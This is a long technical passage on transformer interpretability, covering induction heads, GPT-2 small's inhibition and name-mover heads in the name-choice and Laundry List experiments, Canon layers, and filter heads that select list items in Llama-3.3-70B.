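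The weights support the same explanation. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. A matrix that copies tokens or matches them with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. In the induction heads, both the OV circuit and the QK term above had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads partly because that QK term was large, but a large matrix can also have negative eigenvalues, so the test wasn't circular. The test isn't proof, though, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some tokens it should copy.

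### Sudden formation during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if it continued repeated random sequences in the way described above. They defined in-context learning as how much a model's predictions improve as it gets more text, and measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

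In models with at least two layers, the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It had risen to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and hardly changed afterwards. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed between those two points in training, and the overall training loss had a visible bump in the same period. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never got much better at using context.

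Changes in individual predictions also fit the induction-head explanation. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley". An induction head should cause this error because it raises the probability of "Dursley" after "Mrs", whereas general improvement in the model would not explain the error.

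Still, two things that appear together may have a common cause. Models with more than one layer can form many kinds of composition between heads, and Olsson and colleagues point out that other kinds might form in the same period of training.

### Mixing each key with the one before it

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. They mixed each key with the key of the preceding token:

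new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns separately. When s is near 0, the key at "Petrov" is almost the same as the ordinary key of "Nadia". A single head at the second "Nadia" can then match that key directly and copy "Petrov", so one layer is enough to copy the repeated text.

One-layer models with mixed keys learned to use context in a way that ordinary one-layer models could not, and two-layer models with mixed keys learned to do so earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because mixing the keys directly supplied the missing part of induction. It shows that induction is enough to produce the sudden improvement in small models, but larger models could also use other mechanisms.

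Ablations gave the most direct evidence, showing that induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning score in small models without feed-forward networks. Removing most other heads raised the score, probably because the damaged model predicted tokens less well by ordinary means, which left more for context to improve. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models, and they rate the evidence that induction accounts for most in-context learning in those models as only correlational.

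### Redirecting GPT-2's head 4.11

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 can also copy repeated text without a previous-token head, by using its learned position vectors. An early head at the second "Nadia" attends to the first and copies its position vector. A later head rotates this vector forward by one step and attends to the matching position, that of "Petrov". This is Q-composition, and it doesn't require any mark on "Petrov".

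Yedidia's intervention on head 4.11 shows that GPT-2 also uses the marks. Given the prompt, GPT-2 repeated "turtle" after "ninja" with a probability of 99%. Yedidia then changed 4.11's attention pattern so that the head marked "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

The doubling was necessary because redirecting the head alone made little difference. Yedidia attributes this to later heads also reading the output of the other early previous-token heads, which still marked "turtle". Doubling alone can't explain the switch, because doubling the unaltered head's output should strengthen its mark for "turtle" and so favour that word. So the content of 4.11's output can determine which word GPT-2 copies, but in normal operation the other heads can largely replace it. The result comes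 from one prompt and doesn't show how often GPT-2 uses positions instead.

### Matching more than one token

One preceding token often isn't enough to identify the right continuation. In "Dr Lee Park met Ms Lee Shaw. Dr Lee", an induction head that matches only "Lee" would split its attention between "Park" and "Shaw", but matching "Dr Lee" singles out "Park".

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that match two tokens in a small transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, trained on artificial languages. Each problem consisted of 10 to 20 strings produced by a random set of rules, and the model had to work out from them which symbols could come next. Every test problem used new rules, so the model couldn't rely on remembered sequences.

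The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had previously followed the same two symbols. In the example with names, the first head copies "Dr" to "Lee". Through V-composition, the second head can then pass both "Dr" and "Lee" to "Park". The first head also copies "Dr" to the final "Lee", so the query there contains both words.

Akyürek and colleagues call the layer 5 head an n-gram head. It uses sequences in the prompt itself, whereas the n-gram models in Svete and Cotterell's proof have probabilities fixed in advance. To check whether transformers predict from such matches, Akyürek and colleagues also compared the predictions of whole models using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer was 0.21 from a model that counts what followed the last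 two symbols, and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. A two-layer transformer was closer to a model that uses only the last symbol (0.20) than to one that uses the last two (0.25).

The researchers then built n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained the models on ordinary text. These heads attend equally to every token that followed a match of one, two or three tokens. The heads replaced two of the model's normal layers, so the total size stayed the same. Perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82 in a transformer, a drop of 6.7%. In a different architecture, GLA, it fell by 2.6% with all three match lengths but by only 0.7% with one-token matches, so the longer matches provided most of the benefit. At this size, then, the transformer had not learned to use repeated sequences as well as it could have.

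### Matching by sound or meaning

An induction head can match two different tokens that share a feature, such as meaning or sound, because the marks and queries can contain any feature of a token. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that continued repeated random tokens and also attended to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. Another head matched word categories. In lines of random words that followed fixed templates, it attended from "January bird" mostly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, and not to "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on lines with the right pattern.

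In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) identified the features behind one such match in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem with no earlier "gleam", the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after a line ending in "dream". The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as in the "pink, white and" example. The largest contribution came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

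The output was ordinary copying. The head read a feature for "this token is a line break" and wrote one that makes the model predict a line break. So the match by sound happened entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit did the same job as in the "Nadia Petrov" example. The head helped to predict that the line would end after "gleam", but it did not help to choose that rhyming word, which was already in the text.

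Other heads in the same model match words in different languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers more often match exact tokens, while heads in the middle layers tend to match broader properties. The usual test for induction heads counts only exact repeats, so it underestimates how much of this copying a model does. However, the poem is one of the examples that activate the head most strongly. Splitting its score shows why the head attends where it does, but doesn't measure how much the model's line breaks depend on the head.

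### Joining the pieces of a word

A previous-token head is also useful when a word consists of several tokens. The token "ability" could end "interpretability" or "dependability", with the same token vector in both. If a head at "ability" reads "interpret" from the previous position, later layers can use this information to treat the two tokens as one word. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that frequently attends from "ability" to "interpret", though it has other functions too.

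Copying heads can also complete a word that is split into tokens, such as "Ralph", which becomes "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. Elhage and colleagues saw heads in one-layer models that attend from "R" to an earlier one-token "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". These heads don't need a previous-token head, because the token they attend to already contains the whole name. If the earlier name was also split, an induction head can complete the new one by attending from the new "R" to the earlier "alph". The improvement on "The Dursleys" came from this kind of induction, since the phrase takes up four tokens.

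The evidence that previous-token heads join the pieces of split words is weaker than the evidence that they help copy repeated text. It comes mostly from attention patterns and examples, not from tests of how well a model handles split words when these heads are removed.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls over a long text. Many people use the term more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the model can't find the answer by copying the word that followed an earlier "fast", because "fast" appears only once.

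Function-vector heads seem to matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning. Their outputs represent the task in the examples, such as "give the opposite". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two types by taking the top 2% of heads on a measure of each. The two groups had few heads in common, and the function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers. But many heads that scored high on one measure also scored fairly high on the other, so when the researchers ablated one type, they did not ablate any head in the top 2% for the other. They concluded that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning.

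*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference in three models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some layers repeatedly. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in loss over the course of a text. This second effect grew with position in the text, as one would expect if longer texts offer more sequences to copy. Removing larger numbers of induction heads also lowered few-shot accuracy, more so in the two non-standard models.

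These results narrow the 2022 claim without contradicting it. Induction heads account for much of the benefit of a long text, but a fall in loss can come mostly from repeated names and phrases, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can pick up a new task from examples. Because the groups overlap, it is also an open question whether some function-vector heads develop from induction heads during training.

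### Models with built-in access to the previous token

If so much depends on the previous token, it may be wasteful to make attention heads find it. Some architectures supply it directly through a short convolution, which adds up a fixed number of neighbouring vectors with learned weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, developed a version called Canon layers and reported that they doubled the depth of reasoning that models could learn in artificial tasks. A Canon layer changes the vector h_t at position t to:

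h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The four w vectors are the same at every position. The layer resembles the mixed-key experiment, but it reaches three tokens back and can apply to the whole stream, not only to the keys. In the "Nadia Petrov" example, a Canon layer can put "Nadia" into the stream at "Petrov" before any head runs.

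Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers in transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks, the accuracy on MMLU (a test of knowledge and problem solving), and the share of training tokens that the Canon model saved in reaching the standard model's final MMLU score:

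| Parameters / training tokens | Average: standard → Canon | MMLU: standard → Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion / 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion / 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion / 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion / 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The gains are modest but consistent. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and on the 13-benchmark average the worse Canon run beat the better standard run in all four settings. Canon layers add at most 0.15% more parameters and, with optimised code, slow each training step by 2 to 3%. However, the Canon models also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the table shows the combined effect of both changes. Allen-Zhu reduced the rotary encoding because Canon layers partly replace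 it in locating nearby tokens.

Easier induction probably explains only a small part of the gain from Canon layers. If they helped mainly by replacing the first step of the induction circuit, a single layer near the start of the model should provide most of the benefit. In the artificial reasoning tasks of Part 4.1, using Canon layers in just the first block recovered a small fraction of the improvement. Most of it came from later layers, where the vectors contain much more than a token's identity.

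Two much larger open models also use short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values. Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys, so it closely resembles the 2022 experiment. Both models also apply them to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

A model with built-in access to the previous token still needs the second step, in which a head finds the match far back in the text. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with linear models, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every token. All the linear models had short convolutions, which let them use the previous token directly. The test gave the birth years of five people and then asked the model to complete the sentence about the first person. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time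 and the linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model got above 73%.

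## GPT-2's list head and what it passes on

In the TOPBOTS article, Vig interpreted GPT-2's attention to the two colours in "pink, white and" as helping it choose a word of the same type, "blue". This is plausible, because a list of colours nearly always continues with another colour.

Lists also rarely repeat an item, so the head might attend to "pink" and "white" to keep the model from writing them again. The heatmap would look the same in either case. "Blue" fits both readings because it is a colour that isn't in the list yet.

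Ablating the head could help distinguish the two readings. Without the head, the total probability of colours should fall if it supplies the category, and the probability of "pink" and "white" should rise if it prevents repeats. The "cats, dogs and" patching experiment from earlier would also test Vig's reading. No one seems to have published either experiment for this sentence. Vig's pictures can't show which reading is right, because the tool displayed queries and keys but not values.

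### The same head in other papers

The article gives no layer or head number for the colour picture. The head is probably 8.6, which has the same pattern in Vig's paper on the tool.

Head 8.6 also appears in research on a different task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and 8.6 is one of four heads they call inhibition heads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied what those heads pass to later layers. Neither paper refers to Vig's list pictures. Only the matching number links the list head to the inhibition head. The numbers are comparable because all these papers study the same model and count layers and heads from zero.

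What the head does in ordinary text supports the match. Merullo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on web pages and looked at where the inhibition heads attended most strongly. In text such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", the heads attended to the earlier items of the list. They did this from the commas as well as from words like "and". (Attention to the commas themselves is a separate pattern.)

However, all four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) behaved like this, so any of them could have produced the colour picture. The examples also all have high attention, so they don't show how much of each head's activity involves lists. Vig and Belinkov found that most heads in GPT-2 small respond to several types of pattern.

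### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues used sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Both names are in the text, and the correct one is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

They used the logit difference to measure how strongly the model favours one name. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before the final softmax, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

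They then used path patching to find the heads responsible, starting from the output and working backwards. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was a repeat. The main steps are:

| Heads | Read at | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | second "John" | first "John" | this name is a repeat, and where it came before |
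| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same information |
| Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", as the next word |

The induction heads depend on information from the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. In this circuit, the induction heads help the model avoid a repeated name rather than continue repeated text.

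The name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV circuits of these heads, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, an effect called Q-composition. Patching that connection made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

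The inhibition heads make "John" less likely as the next word, but someone looking at a heatmap of their attention might well conclude the opposite, because they give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51.

Repeating "Mary" makes the model err more often, as expected if it relies on detecting duplicates. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts. The model then gave "John" the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the added length wasn't the cause.

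The circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the probability of the correct name and some that take over when the name movers are missing. With every other head replaced by its average output, these 26 still produced 87% of the logit difference. But the explanation is incomplete. A search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit very differently from the full model. Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand the attention patterns of the inhibition heads. They don't know why 8.6 attends to the second "John", for example, though they know what effect this has.

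### Avoiding a position or a name

The inhibition heads could make the name movers avoid either the word "John" wherever it occurs or a particular position in the text. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for instance, leaves "John" as the repeated name but changes the position of its first occurrence. Replacing the names with random ones in the same order keeps the position information but removes the name information.

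| Position information | Name information | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 3.55 |
| correct | random | 2.45 |
| correct | reversed | 1.77 |
| reversed | correct | −0.99 |
| reversed | random | −1.96 |
| reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model favours "John". When the two kinds of information conflict, position wins. A simple formula describes all six results fairly well:

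logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1 if the name information is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is random. The average error is about 7% of the original difference.

Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of the name later but kept the distance between them. The logit difference was 3.57, almost the same as before, so the position information doesn't seem to be a fixed position such as "token 5". The heads may instead pass on how far back the first "John" is from the second.

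A heatmap of the inhibition heads shows none of this, because they attend to the second "John" and hardly at all to the first. They get the position of the first "John" through V-composition, since earlier heads have already written it into the residual stream at the second "John".

### Splitting a head into 64 channels

Head 8.6 writes to the stream through an OV matrix that can carry 64 separate numbers. Merullo and colleagues wanted to know how much of this capacity the inhibition signal takes up. They split the matrix with the singular value decomposition, a standard method for writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

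W = Σ_k s_k u_kᵀ v_k

Each u_k and v_k is a row of 768 numbers with length 1. The u's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The number s_k, called a singular value, gives the size of piece k. When the head reads a vector x, piece k measures how far x points along u_k and writes a proportional amount along v_k, so it contributes s_k (x · u_k) v_k. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it can pass on only one number at a time.

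The pieces of a head run from 0 to 63, from largest to smallest, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest piece of head 8.6. To find out which pieces a later head uses, Merullo and colleagues calculated the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

The size of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here, W₁ is the OV matrix of an inhibition head, or one piece of it, and W₂ is the QK matrix of head 9.9. For a single piece, s_k and u_k cancel out, and the score is ‖v_k W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖. This ratio measures how strongly the QK circuit of 9.9 responds to the direction that piece writes to.

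Scores for whole matrices were too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. A possible reason is that the squared score of a whole matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its pieces, with weights s_k². As an invented example, suppose that all the pieces are the same size, that 63 of them score 0.03 and that one scores 0.15. The whole matrix then scores 0.035, barely above the 0.03 it would score without the strong piece.

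Scoring the pieces separately gave a much clearer result. Piece 8.6.2 had by far the highest score with head 9.9, five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each. Two pieces of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads. But the K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 had no such outlier, so not every connection between heads uses such a narrow channel.

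A high score shows that two heads are connected but not what passes between them. Head 8.3 had the highest-scoring piece for 9.9 of all the heads before layer 9, but it isn't an inhibition head. Removing that piece lowered the inhibition effect by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In text like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suit the verb and about 5% to nouns that don't.

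### Removing and steering a channel

To test whether the pieces matter, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first occurrence of the other name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary" and −1 if it all goes to the first "John".

They then removed one piece at a time by setting its singular value to zero. Removing the piece with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. These drops are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 pieces in one of four heads with the same function.

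The reverse test is more convincing. Keeping only the piece with the highest composition score in each inhibition head lowered the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, so four pieces out of 256 preserved almost half of the effect. Keeping only the largest piece of each head left a score of just 0.04, which means the inhibition signal is not in the part of the output that these heads write most strongly.

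Merullo and colleagues also controlled a channel directly by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a chosen amount of the direction in which piece 8.10.1 writes. They tested this on 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with it second. A negative amount made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and a positive amount made it avoid the second, regardless of which was correct. Randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

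Since the replacement didn't depend on what head 8.10 was attending to, the information about which name to avoid can't have come from the names. The number in the channel instead indicates "the first one" or "the second one", which agrees with the finding that position matters more than the name.

Changing where head 9.9 attends doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, so the researchers also patched the inhibition channel between pairs of closely matched sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had earlier optimised for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel therefore has nearly as much influence as the best single direction anyone had found by direct search. Patching it can remove the model's preference on average, but often doesn't reverse it.

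### The Laundry List task

When a prompt contains only two names, the inhibition heads need a signal with only two values. Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to see how these heads handle more items. A prompt might be "Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and a plate. First, I will buy the plate, then the pencil and then the". The answer is "cup", the only item the second sentence hasn't mentioned. The second sentence lists the items in random order and uses different wording, so an induction head can't solve the task by continuing the first list.

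The test used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20, drawing on 22 everyday objects. GPT-2 small chose the right object 64% of the time with three objects and only about half the time with four. Accuracy fell further as the lists grew, and the model had a strong bias towards the last object in the first list. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as in the name task.

Steering one channel was no longer enough, because it could move the attention of head 9.9 to the first or last object but not to every object in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore steered three channels at once in the next experiment, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (The paper prints the third as 8.6.10, apparently a slip for 8.10.1.) They set each channel to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all the prompts of a given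 length and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

The three values define a point in a three-dimensional space, which divided into orderly regions. One region directed head 9.9 to the first object and another to the last, with wedges between them for the other objects. The regions depended on an object's place in the list, not on what it was. Each additional object added a wedge and narrowed the existing ones. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

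They then tested whether the map could improve the model's answers. For each prompt, they set the three channels to a point in the region for the correct object:

| Objects | Unmodified model | Channels set to the correct position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 86% |
| 4 | about 51% | – |
| 8 | – | about 51% |

With three objects, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, a relative gain of 34%. The paper's summary gives the improvement as "often" over 20%, which fits a gain in percentage points. With eight objects, the modified model did about as well as the unmodified one did with four. The gains shrank as the lists grew longer.

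This shows that the three channels affect which item the model picks. It isn't a way to make GPT-2 better at the task, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the region.

Merullo and colleagues attribute the errors on long lists to crowding in this space. Crowding can't be the only cause, since the unmodified model is wrong 36% of the time with three objects, when the regions are still large and clear. Most of those errors disappeared when the researchers set the channels correctly, so the model must often produce the wrong signal even when there is room for the right one. With ten objects, each object's region is small and broken up, which limits what even a correct signal can do. The experiment also covered a fixed range of values, and Merullo and colleagues say a different range might have worked better.

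### A list of colours in GPT-2 Medium

A related experiment is closer to Vig's sentence because the items are colours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found the name-choice circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. They then gave the model descriptions such as "there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asked for the colour of the pencil. Each prompt began with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour.

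The model always answered with one of the three colours in the description, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Guessing among the three would give 33%.

The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. The same kind of mover heads copied the answer in both. In the colour task, however, instead of the inhibition heads, the model used heads that carry information about the question to the final token. When the researchers blocked attention from the final token to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing.

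The inhibition heads were still active. One of them, head 12.3 of GPT-2 Medium, attended strongly to the colours in the description and wrote against them. But these heads attended to right and wrong answers alike, so their output didn't help the model choose. Replacing that output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

The researchers then adjusted four heads so that the unhelpful parts of the circuit worked more as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name-choice circuit. The model already had the parts it needed to solve the task but wasn't using them properly.

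### What follows for "pink, white and"

Vig's picture correctly showed what head 8.6 responds to. Years later, researchers looking for something else found that the head attends to earlier list items in ordinary web text. The picture also correctly suggested that those items matter for the next word. But it couldn't show that several other heads share the pattern, or that 8.6 affects the output partly by changing where head 9.9 attends.

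The most important omission is whether the head makes a word more or less likely. In the name task, head 8.6 makes the word it attends to less likely to come next. If it does the same in a list, its attention to "pink" and "white" helps prevent GPT-2 from writing "pink, white and pink". Merullo and colleagues favour this interpretation and argue that the heads perform the same operation in ordinary text as in the two tasks they studied.

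The circuit doesn't explain where "blue" comes from. Head 9.9 copies words already in the text, and "blue" isn't one of them. The inhibition heads can stop it from copying "pink" or "white", but something else has to raise the probability of a new colour. That could be a different set of heads, the feed-forward layers or another of the 64 pieces of head 8.6.

The evidence against Vig's reading is incomplete. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the inhibition heads copy the token they attend to. These heads scored 0%, while head 9.9 scored 100%, which rules out simple copying. But a head that attends to "pink" and passes on only the information that it is a colour could also fail this test, because its top prediction might be a different colour.

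The colour sentence also repeats no item, unlike both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks. In the name task, the inhibition heads pass on information that earlier heads produce when they detect a repeat, so the head may be passing on something else in "pink, white and". To help settle this, one could ablate all four inhibition heads on ordinary lists and measure the probabilities of listed and unlisted colours separately. Ablating 8.6 alone could miss the effect, because the other three might compensate.

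### Other models

Merullo and colleagues also found a similar narrow channel in Pythia-160m, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small. Its inhibition head, 6.6, affects a mover head mainly through a single piece, 6.6.2. Using copies of the model saved earlier in training, they showed that adding this piece to the head strengthened inhibition and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

Larger models also get worse at the Laundry List task as the lists grow, though more slowly. The tests included models from the OPT and Pythia families with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model did well on lists of up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues measured only accuracy in these tests, and they leave open whether the larger models use a higher-capacity version of the same mechanism or a different one.

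The method is also harder to apply to newer models. Rotary position encoding makes a head's QK matrix depend on the distance between tokens, so there is no single matrix to use in the composition score. V-composition scores still work because the rotation doesn't affect the OV circuit.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Laundry List experiments in a newer model, but later work uses the idea of narrow channels. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes every head as a set of channels. Information passes between two tokens only if the tokens together match a pair of directions in the QK circuit and the information matches a direction that the OV circuit reads, with large singular values in both circuits. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies the same decomposition to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.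 In that model, heads that select list items by category also depend on a small part of their query-key matrices.

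## Heads in larger models that pick list items by meaning

GPT-2's inhibition heads mostly pass on an item's place in a list, whatever the item is. Larger models also have heads whose attention depends on what the items mean. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a group of heads attends to the item that fits a question, such as the fruit in a list of objects. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one head often attends to the item that doesn't belong with the others.

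### Moving a question into another prompt

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* studies Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one prompt, the list is "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance", the question asks for the fruit, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". At the colon, head 35.19 attends to "Cherry". The researchers, from Northeastern University, call heads like this filter heads, after the filter function in programming, which returns the items in a list that meet a given condition.

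This pattern could arise in two ways. Earlier layers may already have found the answer, so the head's query contains "cherry" and matches the same word in the list. Or the query may contain the condition "is a fruit", and the head itself finds the item that meets it.

To find out what the head's query contains, the researchers ran the model on the fruit prompt and saved the query at the colon. They then ran it on a second prompt, where the task was to pick the vehicle from a list of a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. The head attended to "Scooter". When they repeated this run with the saved query in place of the head's own, the head attended to "Peach". The second prompt contains no request for a fruit, so the fruit condition must have come from the saved query.

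Moving one head's query often didn't change the model's answer, because the other filter heads still had the original question. The researchers therefore searched for a group of heads to change together. They gave each head a switch m and set its query at the colon to:

new query = m · (query from the fruit prompt) + (1 − m) · (query from the vehicle prompt)

The head gets the moved query when m = 1 and keeps its own when m = 0. An optimisation over 1,024 examples set the switches to raise the logit of the target item ("Peach" here) and lower the logits of the other items, with a penalty for each head selected. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, most of them in the middle layers.

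The researchers selected these 79 heads without using attention patterns, but the heads' combined pattern still focused on the items that fit the question. When the researchers instead chose 79 heads by how much attention they gave the correct item, moving the queries of those heads changed the model's answer less often. So attention helps to find the relevant heads but is not the best way to choose them.

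Moving the queries of all 79 heads made the model prefer the target to every other item in the list in 86.3% of 512 tests, and raised the target's logit by 9.0 on average. The tests used only prompts that the model normally answers correctly, and the target was never the normal answer, so the rate without the intervention would be zero. The rate was also zero for 79 random heads and for 79 induction heads, and it was 0.2% for 79 function-vector heads.

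### The condition and the items

A fruit query might still contain a specific answer, such as "cherry", and match "Peach" only because the two words have similar vectors. To test this, the researchers took queries from prompts whose lists had no correct answer, such as a request for a fruit from a list without any. These queries still worked 80% of the time, so most of the effect doesn't need a specific answer.

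The queries did contain some information about position. When the intervention failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the first prompt's answer. Averaging the queries from several versions of that prompt, with the answer in a different position each time, raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The 86.3% includes this improvement.

To test the keys, the researchers moved the fruit query into the vehicle prompt and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, such as "Peach" and "Watch". The heads then attended to "Watch", and the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of such tests. The query therefore contains what to look for, and each item's key contains what that item is.

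This division also suggests a way to combine conditions. A score is a dot product, so adding two queries adds their scores:

(q_fruit + q_vehicle) · k = q_fruit · k + q_vehicle · k

When two queries are added together, a key that matches either one well should get a high total. The researchers put summed queries into prompts where only one item met either condition, and the model chose that item 65% of the time. That rate is well below the one for single conditions, but none of the prompts in these tests included a request for "a fruit or a vehicle".

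It is less clear what the heads pass on once they have found an item. The researchers patched the heads' outputs between two multiple-choice prompts that listed the same items in different orders. This raised the logits of both the first prompt's answer and the item that had taken its position in the second prompt. The heads may pass on both the item and its position. However, outputs from the earlier filter heads could also carry the question itself to later ones, and the researchers consider the result somewhat inconclusive.

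### Which tasks need the heads

The researchers repeated the search for heads on six tasks. For each one, they then disabled the selected heads by letting the final token read only from the start-of-text token in those heads. The table gives the model's accuracy on prompts that it answered correctly before the change:

| Task | Heads | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
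| Name the fruit | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching option | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first building in the list | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last animal in the list | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the vehicles | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether the list has a kitchen appliance | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

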